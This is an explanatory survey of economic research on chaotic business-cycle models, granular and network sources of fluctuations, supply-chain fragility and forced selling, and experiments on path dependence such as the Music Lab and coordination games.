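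Benhabib and Day (1981), in *Rational choice and erratic behaviour*, derived the hump from consumers' tastes. Someone who has eaten out a little may want to do it more, but someone who has eaten out every night may be sick of restaurants. Day (1986), in *A note on endogenous preferences and adaptive economizing*, argued that such a person's choices can settle into habits, cycle or vary erratically, depending on income and prices. Ysander (1986), in *Comment on Day*, replied that the next step was to show that these mechanisms are probable as well as possible, and suspected that the real puzzle might be why total demand looks so stable. This is a serious difficulty for the theory, because erratic choices by millions of consumers would largely cancel out if they were out of step with one another.

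In *Irregular growth cycles* (Day, 1982), the hump is in the growth of capital because, beyond some point, more capital lowers productivity, for example through pollution. In the simplest version, capital again follows the logistic equation, and chaos requires capital to multiply by about 3.5 to 4 in a single period when it is scarce. That would be absurd over a year but not over thirty years, when it averages between 4% and 5% a year. Such a model might describe the very long run, but it cannot explain a recession.

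Chaos can also arise when people are far-sighted. *Competitive chaos* (1986) gives examples of economies in which the best possible plan for saving and investment is chaotic. According to *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, equilibrium models with standard parameter values can generate chaos even without market frictions, but there is no definitive evidence of chaos in real economies.

Some early claims of chaos were weaker than they sounded because they relied on a theorem by the mathematicians Li and Yorke. Under this theorem, a continuous map in one variable that has a cycle of period three also has cycles of every other length and a set of starting points from which the path never settles into any cycle. Grandmont (1984), in *On Endogenous Competitive Business Cycles*, objected that this set may be so thin that nobody would ever observe it. For example, the logistic equation with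 *m* near 3.83 meets the theorem's condition, but almost every path ends up repeating roughly 0.50, 0.96 and 0.15. Day and Pianigiani (1991), in *Statistical Dynamics and Economics*, accept the point and add that the smallest rounding error would move a computer's path out of the chaotic set. A positive Lyapunov exponent for typical starting points is therefore better evidence of chaos than a cycle of period three.

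### Cycles with perfect foresight

Grandmont wanted to show that an economy could fluctuate forever without shocks, mistakes or unsold goods. In the model, published in Econometrica in 1985, people live for two periods, working and saving money in the first and spending it in the second. Everyone foresees prices correctly along the cycles.

The nonlinearity comes from two opposite effects of the return on savings. A higher return makes saving more attractive, but it also means that a smaller sum is enough for old age. If the second effect outweighs the first once the return is high enough, the curve relating savings to their return bends back, and cycles become possible. This happens when the old have a much higher "relative risk aversion" than the young. Relative risk aversion measures how fast the value of an extra euro falls as a person gets richer. The name is slightly misleading here,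 because the model has no uncertainty.

In a computer experiment, Grandmont held relative risk aversion at 0.5 for the young and raised it from 2 to 16 for the old. Cycles of length two, four, eight and so on appeared in turn, and the doublings ended when risk aversion among the old reached about 8. At that value, doubling an old person's wealth cuts the worth of an extra euro to 1/256 of what it was. For a young person, the same change cuts it only to about 70% of what it was. Grandmont considered 8 compatible with the estimates then available, but those were averages over whole populations, and the model requires a wide gap between the generations.

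Each period in the model also lasts half an adult life, so even the shortest cycle takes a whole adult life, far longer than any business cycle. In addition, the equation that Grandmont iterated runs backwards, from next period's savings to this period's. Because the curve has a hump, two different values of next period's savings can be consistent with the same savings now, and which one follows depends on what people expect. Sensitive dependence in the backward equation therefore does not show how well anyone could forecast this economy.

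Goenka, Kelly and Spear (1998), in *Endogenous strategic business cycles*, found chaos for a much broader range of preferences than Grandmont had, using a model in which traders interact strategically instead of taking prices as given. Extreme preferences are therefore not essential for chaos, but people in the model still live for only two periods, so each period represents half a lifetime.

### Traders who switch between forecasts

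In the best-known chaotic model of a financial market, the nonlinearity comes from traders changing their minds about how to forecast. Brock and Hommes (1998), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model*, let traders choose between a safe asset and a share. The share has a fundamental value, which is the value today of its expected dividends. Let *x*<sub>t</sub> be the gap between the price and that value. Fundamentalists expect the gap to close, and pay a cost *C* each period for their research. Trend followers expect the gap to be *g* times the last one they saw, and pay nothing. If the safe asset turns each euro into *R* euros, and *n*<sub>t</sub> is the fraction of trend followers, the market clears when

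*R* *x*<sub>t</sub> = *n*<sub>t</sub> *g* *x*<sub>t−1</sub>

Traders then compare the latest profits of the two methods, net of cost. Writing *U*<sub>T</sub> for the trend followers' profit and *U*<sub>F</sub> for the fundamentalists',

*n* = e<sup>β*U*<sub>T</sub></sup> / (e<sup>β*U*<sub>T</sub></sup> + e<sup>β*U*<sub>F</sub></sup>)

The number β is the intensity of choice. When it is zero, traders ignore profits and split evenly between the methods. When it is infinite, they all pick whichever just did better.

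Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, works through the case *g* = 1.2, *R* = 1.1 and *C* = 1. When the price is near its fundamental value, the two forecasts almost agree and earn almost the same before costs, so the fraction of trend followers, *n*, is 1/(1 + e<sup>−β</sup>). The gap between the price and its fundamental value is multiplied by 1.2*n*/1.1 each period, so it grows if *n* is more than 11/12, which requires β to exceed ln 11, or about 2.4. A small gap shrinks by about 4% a period when β is 2 and trend followers make up 88% of the market, but grows by about 6% a period when β is 3.6 and they make up 97%.

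Above the first threshold, the price settles either above or below the fundamental value, depending on where it started. At a β of about 3.33, both resting points become unstable and the price begins to circle around one of them. By 3.6 the motion is chaotic. When the price is close to the fundamental value, few traders find research worth paying for, and trend followers push the price away. As the gap widens, fundamentalists earn more by betting against it, until enough traders join them to bring the price back. Research is then no longer worth its cost, and traders drop it again. Feedback is positive near the fundamental value and negative far from it, and traders switch strategies too readily for the price to settle in between.

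The parameter values are less well established than the mechanism. The fundamental value is always stable if *g* is below *R*, and prices may diverge to infinity if *g* is above *R*² (1.21 here), unless something else restrains the trend followers. No one can observe the intensity of choice directly, and its size depends on the units in which traders measure profit. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026), which still includes Brock and Hommes's market among its models, allows it any value from zero upwards.

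Whether chaos appears also depends on which forecasts traders can choose from. Hommes describes a version with fundamentalists, permanent optimists and permanent pessimists, in which research costs nothing. Cycles start at a β of about 37, but no value of β produces chaos. In the limit the price repeats every four periods and all three groups earn the same on average, so the fundamentalists do not drive the others out, contrary to Milton Friedman's argument. Chaos returns if the optimists and pessimists also follow trends. In *Complex Dynamics in Equilibrium Asset Pricing Models with Boundedly Rational, Heterogeneous Agents*, Beaumount, Guan and Kercheval have investors learn how prices form instead of switching rules, and again find that the market may converge or turn chaotic depending on the parameters. Chaos can thus arise in many reasonable models of trading, though hardly any make it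 inevitable.

### Random noise and long-run averages

News also subjects real markets to random shocks, which limit how far ahead anyone can forecast a chaotic system. Suppose each step of the logistic map adds a shock of about 1% of the range. Even someone who knew the starting value perfectly would have an error of about 1% after one step, so the forecast horizon could not be much longer than ln(100)/ln 2, or between six and seven steps. Better measurement of the starting point cannot remove this limit, which arises even without Lorenz's many scales.

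Hommes tested a forecasting method on returns from a chaotic version of the asset market with four types of trader. The method searched past returns for stretches resembling the most recent one and averaged what came next. It worked well on the purely chaotic series, but its advantage over simply predicting the average return quickly faded as Hommes added noise. In the market with two types of trader, the price stayed above the fundamental value without noise, but a little noise made it jump between the regions above and below that value.

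Noise can produce irregular swings even without chaos. In an earlier model by Brock and Hommes, farmers either buy a perfect price forecast or assume that the last price will continue. If all farmers always switch to the method that has performed better and there is no noise, the price always ends up at its equilibrium. Small random shocks are enough to keep pushing it away, and the farmers then alternate irregularly between the two methods. The resulting swings are hard to distinguish from chaos using prices alone, which is one reason economists need separate statistical tests for chaos in real data.

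The long-run odds of where *x* will be can be calculated, even though its position a hundred steps ahead cannot be predicted. Because the logistic map doubles an angle, a typical path spreads its angles evenly in the long run, so *x* spends a third of its time below ¼, a third between ¼ and ¾, and a third above ¾. Day and Pianigiani set out when this works in general. If a chaotic system has a single long-run pattern that attracts almost all starting points, the average along almost any path equals the average over that pattern. In the terms used earlier, such a system is both sensitive to initial conditions and ergodic.

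The condition can fail in the Brock–Hommes market without noise, where a path that starts above the fundamental value may stay above it, so even its average price depends on where it began. Day and Pianigiani also warn that real economies "do not hold still in the long run". The odds calculated from one set of tastes, technologies and laws apply only while these remain in place, and a slowly changing economy may not stay the same long enough to reveal those odds.

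### Coexisting cycles in recent models

Researchers still study economic chaos. Bouchaud thinks that large systems whose parts influence one another unequally, including networks of firms that adjust prices and change suppliers, usually oscillate endlessly or become chaotic. Herho (2026), in *The butterfly effect in economics*, offers students software for a chaotic three-equation model of interest rates, investment and prices. *Topological characterisation of a chaotic attractor with an additional branch* (2025) reports chaos in equations fitted to French economic data, including inflation and unemployment, although such equations can be chaotic even if the economy is not.

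Other recent models produce irregular fluctuations without generating chaos themselves. *A conceptual model for growth by Capital-Education investments* (2025) adds a series from a known chaotic system to the rate of investment. National product then fluctuates chaotically, but only because of the added series. In *Endogenous business cycles via state-dependent saving and noise-induced metastability* (2026), the saving rate depends on the state of the economy, which gives the economy two stable states. Random shocks occasionally move it from one to the other, producing expansions and contractions of unpredictable length. A forecaster could tell which state the economy is in and how long that state typically lasts, but not when the next switch will come.

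*The addicted predator—prey model* (Chung and Dávila-Fernández, 2026) adds opioid addiction to Richard Goodwin's 1967 growth cycle. In Goodwin's model, high employment raises wages, high wages squeeze profits and investment, and the resulting unemployment brings wages down again. In the extended model, addiction rises when the wage share falls, and it lowers productivity. Under otherwise identical conditions, the economy can then follow any of several regular cycles of different sizes, depending on its starting point. Chung and Dávila-Fernández state that the model has no chaotic attractor. A small error in measuring the starting point matters only if that point lies near the boundary between starting points that lead to different cycles.

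The same starting model can also lead to chaos. *Profits, Cycles, and Chaos* first modifies Goodwin's equations so that they produce stable cycles, and then adds seasonal changes in the labour force or productivity. Under some conditions the cycles become chaotic. Statisticians would have difficulty seasonally adjusting such data, because the seasonal pattern would no longer be separate from the business cycle.

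## Small shocks and large crises in models and firm data

The chaotic models describe an economy with a handful of variables. A real economy contains millions of firms, and each has its own strikes, inventions and failed products. Such events ought to cancel out. If *N* firms of equal size grow at rates that vary independently, with a standard deviation of σ, the growth rate of their total output has a standard deviation of only

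σ / √*N*

because good and bad luck offset each other more completely as the number of firms rises.

In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) put σ at 12% a year, based on the 100 largest US firms. With that σ, total output would vary by 1.2% a year in an economy of 100 equal firms, but by only 0.012% in an economy of a million. Actual output varies by about 1% a year, and Bouchaud puts the figure for US growth since 1950 at 2.5%. An economy of equal firms would vary by as much as 1% only if it had 144 firms or fewer, and the United States had 5.5 million in 1997.

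Economists usually attribute the fluctuations to common shocks, such as wars or policy changes, because a shock that hits every firm does not average out. But Gabaix objects that the known common shocks do not easily explain most of the fluctuations. In the 1990s Ben Bernanke and two colleagues called this the puzzle of "small shocks, large cycles".

### Very large firms and hub suppliers

Gabaix's answer is that firms are far from equal. If firm *i* accounts for a share *s*<sub>i</sub> of output, the volatility of the total is

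σ<sub>GDP</sub> = σ √(*s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *s*<sub>N</sub>²)

Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight. One firm with 5% of output adds as much variance as a hundred firms with 0.5% each. Firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of its size, and so on. In an economy of a million firms that followed this law exactly, the largest would produce 7% of output, and total output would vary by about 1.1% a year. Having a hundred times as many firms would lower this only to 0.8%, whereas if all firms were the same size, the same increase would cut the variation by 90%. Gabaix's simulations, which draw firm sizes at random, give a median of 1.4% for a million firms.

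For the actual US economy in 2008, Gabaix weighted each firm by its sales as a fraction of GDP, because a firm that gets 1% more from the same inputs adds 1% of its total sales to the economy. The square root in the formula then comes to 5.3%, which implies that productivity varies by about 0.6% a year. Output varies more than productivity because people work more and firms invest more in good times. To allow for this, Gabaix multiplied by 2.6, which gives 1.7% for output. The multiplier is the average of three theoretical values between 1.5 and 4.5, so the result could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. Even at the low end of that range, shocks to single firms are large enough to matter.

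To look for these shocks year by year, Gabaix also measured how far productivity growth at each of the 100 largest US firms differed from the average, and added up the differences, weighted by sales. The total accounts for about a third of the variation in US GDP growth, but this correlation could also arise because changes in the wider economy affect large firms. Gabaix imagines a giant firm that produces half of all output while a million tiny firms produce the rest. Suppose output rises by 3% because the giant grows by 6%, while the tiny firms do not grow on average. A general boom cannot be the explanation, because it would have lifted the tiny firms too, and bad luck at a million independent firms would not cancel out nearly all of that growth. Real data are less clear-cut, since a large firm may respond more strongly to a boom than others do, and Gabaix calls the evidence tentative.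 The cause is easy to trace when a single firm dominates, as in Finland in 2000, when the telephone maker Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points of the country's growth.

Firms also depend on one another for inputs. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) models sectors that buy from each other. Suppose there are 400 sectors, each has independent shocks of 10%, and labour makes up half of costs. Total output varies by 0.5% if the sectors do not trade with each other, and by the same amount if each buys equally from all the others, because every sector's shock has the same small weight. If all of them buy their inputs from one hub, output varies by 5%, because half of any shock to the hub reaches the total. Dividing the economy into more sectors does not reduce this variation. Links between sectors therefore amplify shocks only when some suppliers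 matter much more than others.

A hub can be hard to see because it may supply only a few sectors that are themselves important suppliers. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, who asked the US Senate in November 2008 to rescue Ford's rivals General Motors and Chrysler. Mulally argued that their collapse would bring down the suppliers they shared with Ford and disrupt Ford's production within days. In data on US industries, a measure that takes account of customers' customers implies that dividing the economy a hundred times more finely would at most halve its volatility, whereas volatility would fall to a tenth if sectors were equal. The estimate from the data assumes that the pattern continues at finer levels than the data cover.

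The two explanations overlap. In the network model, a sector's influence on output equals its share of total sales, so a highly connected sector is also a large one. The network helps explain why that sector is large and why its customers rise and fall together. In both models, the effect on output is proportional to the shock, so they account for ordinary fluctuations more readily than for sudden crises. Still, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi showed in *The Network Origins of Large Economic Downturns* that links between sectors can make deep recessions frequent even if extreme shocks to single sectors are rare.

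### A sandpile of orders

In *Aggregate fluctuations from independent sectoral shocks* (1993), Per Bak, Kan Chen, José Scheinkman and Michael Woodford proposed a model in which the same small order may be filled from stock or set off production across the whole economy. Firms are arranged in rows. Consumers buy from the top row, and each firm buys from two firms in the row below. Firms can make goods only in batches of two. A firm with a unit in stock sells it and orders nothing. A firm with no stock makes two units, sells one, keeps the other, and orders one unit from each of its two suppliers, which may also be out of stock.

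In the long run a store is empty half the time, so an order has an even chance of causing two more and on average causes exactly one. Bouchaud explains why this value is special in terms of *R*, the average number of further events that each event causes. If *R* is below 1, a cascade dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *R*) events, which is 10 when *R* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *R* is above 1, a single event can spread through the whole system. When *R* equals 1, the system is at a critical point and cascades have no typical size. In the simplest case, cascades a hundred times larger are only ten times rarer.

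*R* would normally equal 1 only by coincidence, but some systems settle there on their own, which physicists call self-organised criticality. In a pile of sand that grows grain by grain, the slope steepens until avalanches carry away as much sand as arrives, and then stays near that angle. Inventories have the same effect in the 1993 model. A firm cannot keep buying more or less than it sells, so each order must lead to one further order on average.

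The avalanches depend on lumpy production. If firms could make any quantity, each would order just what it had sold, and output would follow consumers' purchases smoothly. Gabaix objects that the model produces more extreme fluctuations than real economies have.

### Supply chains with thin inventories

*Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a more realistic model of supply chains. Each firm needs several inputs in fixed proportions, so a shortage of one stops production however much the firm has of the others. Productivity varies randomly and independently across firms. Firms order enough for the next period plus a safety stock, part of which spoils. When a supplier runs short, it divides what it has among its customers in proportion to their orders. Prices play no part in the model.

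There is a critical level of inventories. Above it, shortages stay local. Below it, a large economy almost certainly collapses sooner or later, even though no shock ever hits all firms at once. Martin and colleagues worked out the level for goods that spoil quickly. Let *b* be a firm's usable stock as a multiple of what it needs for the next period, and *K* the number of inputs. The unluckiest supplier determines how much a firm can make, and the more suppliers there are, the unluckier the worst of them is likely to be. The worst of *K* shocks multiplies output by roughly e<sup>−2σ√ln *K*</sup>, while the safety stock multiplies what is available by *b*. A shortage fades as it passes down the chain if the product of these two factors is above 1, so the critical stock is

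*b*<sub>c</sub> = e<sup>2σ√ln *K*</sup>

With six inputs and shocks of 12%, a firm needs a stock about 38% larger than its requirement for the next period. Shocks of 26% raise this critical stock to twice the requirement.

In the model, collapse can be hard to forecast because an economy just past the threshold can look healthy for a long time. Collapse takes about 10 periods if shocks are 10% larger than the economy can bear, and about 100 if they are 1% larger. Forecasters have more warning before the economy crosses the threshold, because total output becomes far more volatile as inventories approach the critical level.

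When firms have *M* suppliers for each input, the largest shock that the economy can bear rises with the square root of *M*, so a second supplier raises it by about 41%. With enough suppliers, this threshold disappears. The chance that all *M* suppliers of an input have a below-average period at the same time is 1 in 2<sup>*M*</sup>. A firm with ten inputs can therefore expect to have fewer than one such input once *M* exceeds 3.3, which means four suppliers for each input. This calculation assumes that firms can switch suppliers immediately and that the suppliers' troubles are unrelated, and neither is true in a pandemic or a war.

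Martin and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms towards the threshold, because inventories are expensive and crises are rare, but they do not model this drift. Their co-author Bouchaud shows elsewhere how it can arise, using the restaurant with two stable states. The owner earns most at 30 euros, the highest price that keeps the room full, and gets no warning that this price is also the most dangerous. Whether supply chains behave like this depends on how firms respond to near misses. If a firm that runs out of a part once keeps larger stocks for years afterwards, the economy may stay well away from the threshold.

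### Forced selling

In finance, equity, the part of an investor's assets not financed by debt, serves as the safety stock. A fund with assets of 100 and debt of 90 has equity of 10, so its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is 10. Suppose the fund or its lenders insist on keeping leverage at 10.

If prices fall by 1%, the assets are worth 99 and the equity is 9, so leverage rises to 11. With equity of 9, the fund may hold only 90 in assets, so the loss of 1 forces it to sell 9 and repay debt with the proceeds.

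Now suppose that a sale of 9 lowers the price by 0.5%, and that other sales lower it in proportion to their size. The fund's remaining 90 loses 0.45, which leaves assets of 89.55 and equity of 8.55. The fund can now hold at most 85.5, so it sells another 4.05, and the price falls by a further 0.225%. The third sale is 1.73, and the sales keep shrinking until the price ends about 1.9% below where it started.

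If the market is thinner, so that a sale of 9 lowers the price by 1%, the second sale is 8.1 and the third is 6.6. The price ends about 5% down, so doubling the price impact has made the further fall after the original 1% more than four times as large. Bouchaud points out that price impact tends to increase in a crisis, because dealers become less willing to trade when prices swing, and their reluctance makes prices swing more.

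The 1% fall triggers the loop, but the leverage and the thin market create the vulnerability. At a target leverage of 5, the same fall would force a first sale of only 4. The sales also hurt other funds that hold the same assets, even if they have never lent to the first fund or borrowed from it. But the loop occurs only when sellers cannot wait and too few buyers have cash. A fund can avoid the first sale if its lenders cannot demand early repayment and it tolerates higher leverage for a while.

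### Firms after natural disasters

Earthquakes and hurricanes provide a direct test of whether damage spreads between firms, because they strike some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to business. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat (2016) identified supply links from the requirement that listed US companies name their largest customers. They compared companies whose suppliers had been hit by a major natural disaster with companies whose suppliers had not, controlling for disasters that struck the customers themselves. A disaster at a supplier lowered its customers' sales growth by two to three percentage points. The losses were larger when the supplier made specialised inputs that were hard to replace. They also spread to the customers' other suppliers, as one would expect if a factory that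 lacks one part stops buying the rest.

In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Vasco Carvalho, Makoto Nirei and colleagues (2021) used the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan as a larger test. They followed Japanese firms outside the disaster area, using a credit-reporting agency's records of who supplied whom. Sales growth fell by three to four percentage points at customers of firms in the disaster area, and by about three points at those firms' suppliers. Firms further along the supply chain suffered too. Using these results in an equilibrium model, they estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's growth over the following year by 0.47 percentage points, although the worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5% of the country's output.

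Both comparisons establish causation more firmly than Gabaix's yearly correlations can, because booms and slumps do not cause earthquakes. But they are less informative about the whole economy. If an unaffected firm wins orders that its rival can no longer fill, the gap between the two firms widens even though total output has not fallen. The national figure for Japan therefore had to come from a model.

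The results support a central assumption of the inventory model, that firms cannot quickly replace a missing input. Martin and colleagues also cite French evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic that firms with low inventories lost more output. But the Japanese economy did not collapse after one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded, so it was evidently not on the fragile side of the threshold, though it may have been close.

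### Whether economies are close to a critical state

In *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics and Finance*, Bouchaud proposes that a drift towards the critical point could explain the large swings in both output and share prices. The idea is attractive because it needs neither large hidden shocks nor a lucky choice of parameters. It also has some empirical support. When one firm raises its prices, its customers may have to raise theirs, and Bouchaud reports an estimate that each price rise causes about 0.9 more on average. That is high, but it implies an average cascade of only ten price rises, including the first.

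In 2026, after reviewing a long list of such models, Bouchaud conceded that the field has "many more narratives than we have hard empirical evidence". The evidence he says would help includes very large fluctuations that occur more often than a bell curve allows, and disturbances that take a long time to die away. An economy near a critical point should have both properties, while a chaotic economy far from such a point need not have either. He also holds that the burden of proof lies with those who believe that economies settle quickly into equilibrium. It is fair to ask for proof from anyone who assumes this, but doing so provides no evidence that economies are near a critical point.

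Large fluctuations alone cannot show that an economy behaves like a sandpile, because Gabaix's unequal firms produce them too. This weakens the case made in *Sandpile Economics* (Vallarino, 2026), which used global input–output data to estimate how often disruptions of different sizes occur. It found that frequency declines slowly with size, as it would in a sandpile, and that alternative routes for inputs became steadily scarcer between 2000 and 2014. But the size pattern is compatible with several explanations, and the period contains only one global financial crisis. The steady loss of alternative routes is also odd for a sandpile, which stays near its critical slope.

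Cascades of failure do not require a critical state either. In *Rigidity and default in production networks* (Como, Fagnani and colleagues, 2026), markets clear and firms use all the information they have, but they must borrow and order their inputs before they know how productive they and their suppliers will be. A sector then defaults when the shocks from its suppliers are worse than its own, and its default can lead to others further down the chain. A small sector can do disproportionate damage, as semiconductor makers did during the pandemic.

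Equilibrium models also have problems. Martin and colleagues cite the economist François Geerolf's calculation that, in one well-known equilibrium model, gas prices would have had to rise 35-fold to balance supply and demand during the European gas crisis of 2022. In practice, much of the adjustment came through rationing.

The strongest objection to the granular and network explanations is that Gabaix's and Acemoglu's calculations let the economy adjust fully to each set of shocks before the next arrives. *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* (Mandel and Veetil, 2026) lets new shocks arrive while the effects of old ones are still spreading. Positive and negative shocks from different times then partly cancel as they move through supply chains. On a reconstructed network of US firms, output growth was about a tenth as volatile as in the usual calculation. If that is right, independent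 shocks to firms explain very little of the business cycle, and the original puzzle remains unsolved.

Earlier simulations by Bouchaud and others had found instead that slow adjustment makes output more volatile. Mandel and Veetil trace part of the disagreement to measurement, because slow adjustment can make the level of output wander further while making its growth from one period to the next smoother. The rest comes from their model's assumption that markets clear in every period and firms hold no inventories, so no factory ever stands idle for lack of a part. The disaster studies show that real firms do lose output when a supplier fails, which is evidence against applying the cancellation result to severe disruptions. The result may well hold for the small shocks of an ordinary year, which a normal stock of parts would absorb.

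## Experiments that run the same market many times

The Japanese earthquake study compared firms with different luck, but they all belonged to one economy with one history. To test whether history decides an outcome, a researcher can start several copies of a market in the same state and compare how they end. If the copies have the same products and similar people but end differently, something that happened along the way must have caused the difference. Records of real markets cannot provide this comparison because each market runs only once.

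### Eight histories for 48 songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, made the comparison using pop music. Their website, the Music Lab, let visitors listen to 48 songs, rate them and download them for free. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website for American teenagers and young adults. The researchers wanted unknown bands, so they excluded any that toured widely or had many fans online. A student-radio DJ and a music editor checked the bands and songs and recognised none of them.

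The website assigned visitors to groups at random. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs, so they chose independently. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and nobody saw the counts from another world. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first run, songs appeared in random order. In the second, each of the eight worlds listed its most downloaded songs first.

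Visitors favored songs that were already popular, especially in the second run. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that in the first run a visitor had about a 20% chance of listening to the song that was currently most popular and a 7% chance of listening to a song of average popularity. In the second run the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

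The researchers measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and close to 1 when one song has them all. In both runs, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group. The coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds in the first run and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. Among independent listeners in the second run, it was 0.19. With 48 songs, a coefficient of 0.19 means that two songs picked at random differ in market share by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 points for a coefficient of 0.50.

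Unpredictability needed a measure of its own, because a market could be very unequal and still produce the same hits every time. Write *m*<sub>ij</sub> for song *i*'s share of downloads in world *j*. The song's unpredictability is the average of

|*m*<sub>ij</sub> − *m*<sub>ik</sub>|

over all 28 pairs of worlds *j* and *k*, and the market's unpredictability is the average over all songs. Any two groups of 700 people will differ somewhat by luck. To allow for this, the researchers split the independent group into random halves a thousand times and measured how far the halves differed. In both runs, the worlds differed from one another by more than that. Unpredictability was also about 50% higher in the second run than in the first, but this increase is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.06.

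A song's quality still affected its success. The researchers measured quality by the song's share of downloads among independent listeners. Salganik and Watts later called this measure "appeal", because popularity is not the same as artistic merit. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Market shares varied most for the best songs, so failure was easier to predict than success.

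A song's average rank over the eight worlds was almost the same in both runs, with a correlation of 0.93. Averaging over eight histories therefore shows a good deal about which songs people like. A record company sees only one history, so it cannot tell how much of a hit's success came from the song and how much from luck.

No song got all the downloads in any world, so the worlds look more like the Pólya urn, where shares can settle at many levels, than like Arthur's model, where one technology ends up with everything. The leads were also based on few downloads. Each world in the second run recorded about 1,000, or 21 per song, and the typical visitor listened to one song and downloaded none. Salganik and colleagues doubt that more visitors would have changed the results much, because inequality and unpredictability had levelled off by the end. This is reasonable for the next few hundred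 visitors, but a much longer run might have given good songs time to recover.

Teenagers might also follow the crowd more than other people. Salganik and Watts therefore repeated the second run with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by emailing participants in an unrelated study. The new participants were older and more international, and there were only two worlds with download counts. The songs' success was again more unequal and less predictable in these worlds than in the independent group, but the songs that did well were often different from before. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but came fifth in one of the new worlds and sixth in the other.

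Unpredictability seemed lower with the new participants, perhaps because each of them listened to twice as many songs, so fewer good songs went unheard. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and conversations between friends. The Music Lab experiments show that social influence can make success unpredictable, but how unpredictable depends on how the market presents its products and how widely people search.

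### False popularity and random early success

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether a market could correct a false popularity ranking. They reversed the true ranking, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded, and let 12,207 participants listen to songs and choose which to download. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the reversed ranking as a whole did not last, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity. The false information also reduced the total number of downloads.

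The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt explains such recoveries in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. Even if many people choose the most popular option, others choose the best one, and their choices give later people a reason to do the same. Suppose there are two songs, and 70% of listeners always take the one that is ahead while 30% take the better one. If the worse song gets ahead, it receives 70% of new downloads and stays ahead. If only 40% take the leading song, the better song receives 60% of new downloads and eventually overtakes the worse one, however far behind it started.

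Participants in the Music Lab had to listen to a song before they could download it, which helped them notice good songs with low download counts. Buyers of machines or software systems often cannot try competing options as easily, so their mistakes may last longer.

In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) used real websites to test whether early success leads to more success. They gave money to randomly chosen new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and ran similar experiments with product reviews, online petitions and awards for Wikipedia editors. On Kickstarter, 70% of the projects that received a gift went on to attract money from other people, compared with 39% of those that did not. Because the researchers chose the recipients at random, differences in project quality cannot explain the gap.

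However, larger gifts had little more effect than small ones. In Arthur's model, rivals can share the market when feedback levels off like this, so the field experiments are stronger evidence for positive feedback than for runaway success. The follow-up period was also limited, and a first donation may matter mainly because it shows that a project is genuine.

### Coordination games and the first round

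Music listeners can ignore the crowd at no cost. In a coordination game, each player's pay depends directly on what the others do. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, used such games to study how groups settle on one of several equilibria. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, describes the setup. Groups of nine people chose an "effort" from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds, without talking to each other. In the main version, a player who chose *x* when the median, or middle, choice was *M* earned this many dollars:

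0.6 + 0.1*M* − 0.05(*M* − *x*)²

The last term is a penalty for differing from the median, so if everyone chooses the same effort, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Each of the seven effort levels is therefore an equilibrium. A group that settles at 7 earns $1.30 per person each round, and a group that settles at 1 earns $0.70. In every group, the first-round median, which the experimenters called a "historical accident", remained the median in all later rounds.

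Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had earlier tried a harsher rule, under which pay depended on the lowest effort in the group, so a single cautious player could lower everyone's pay. Large groups of 14 to 16 people started with efforts similar to those in the median game, but fell towards the lowest effort wherever they started. The outcome was bad but not path dependent, as with the identical buyers in Arthur's second example.

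A group's history could still affect the outcome under the harsher rule. In a later experiment, the organisers started with small groups and added a few players at a time. If the newcomers could see what the group had done before, large groups often kept up a high effort, which groups that started large never managed. If newcomers could not see the history, coordination broke down. Crawford (2015), in *Overview of Behavioral Game Theory*, reports that 12 of 14 pairs reached the best outcome when the same two people played together throughout, but that there was no trend towards it when partners changed every round.

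The clearest demonstration of sensitivity to the first round comes from Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*. Seven players each chose a number from 1 to 14, saw the median, and chose again, for 15 rounds. Here are some of the payoffs in cents:

| Player's choice | Median 3 | Median 7 | Median 8 | Median 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 72 | 1 | −48 |
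| 5 | 52 | 83 | 46 | 15 |
| 10 | −37 | 40 | 89 | 104 |
| 12 | −100 | −5 | 78 | 112 |

The best reply to a median of 7 is 5, while the best reply to a median of 8 is 10. Players who respond to the last median therefore push it from 7 down to an equilibrium at 3, or from 8 up to an equilibrium at 12. Economists call this the "continental divide" game, after the line in North America that separates rivers flowing to different oceans.

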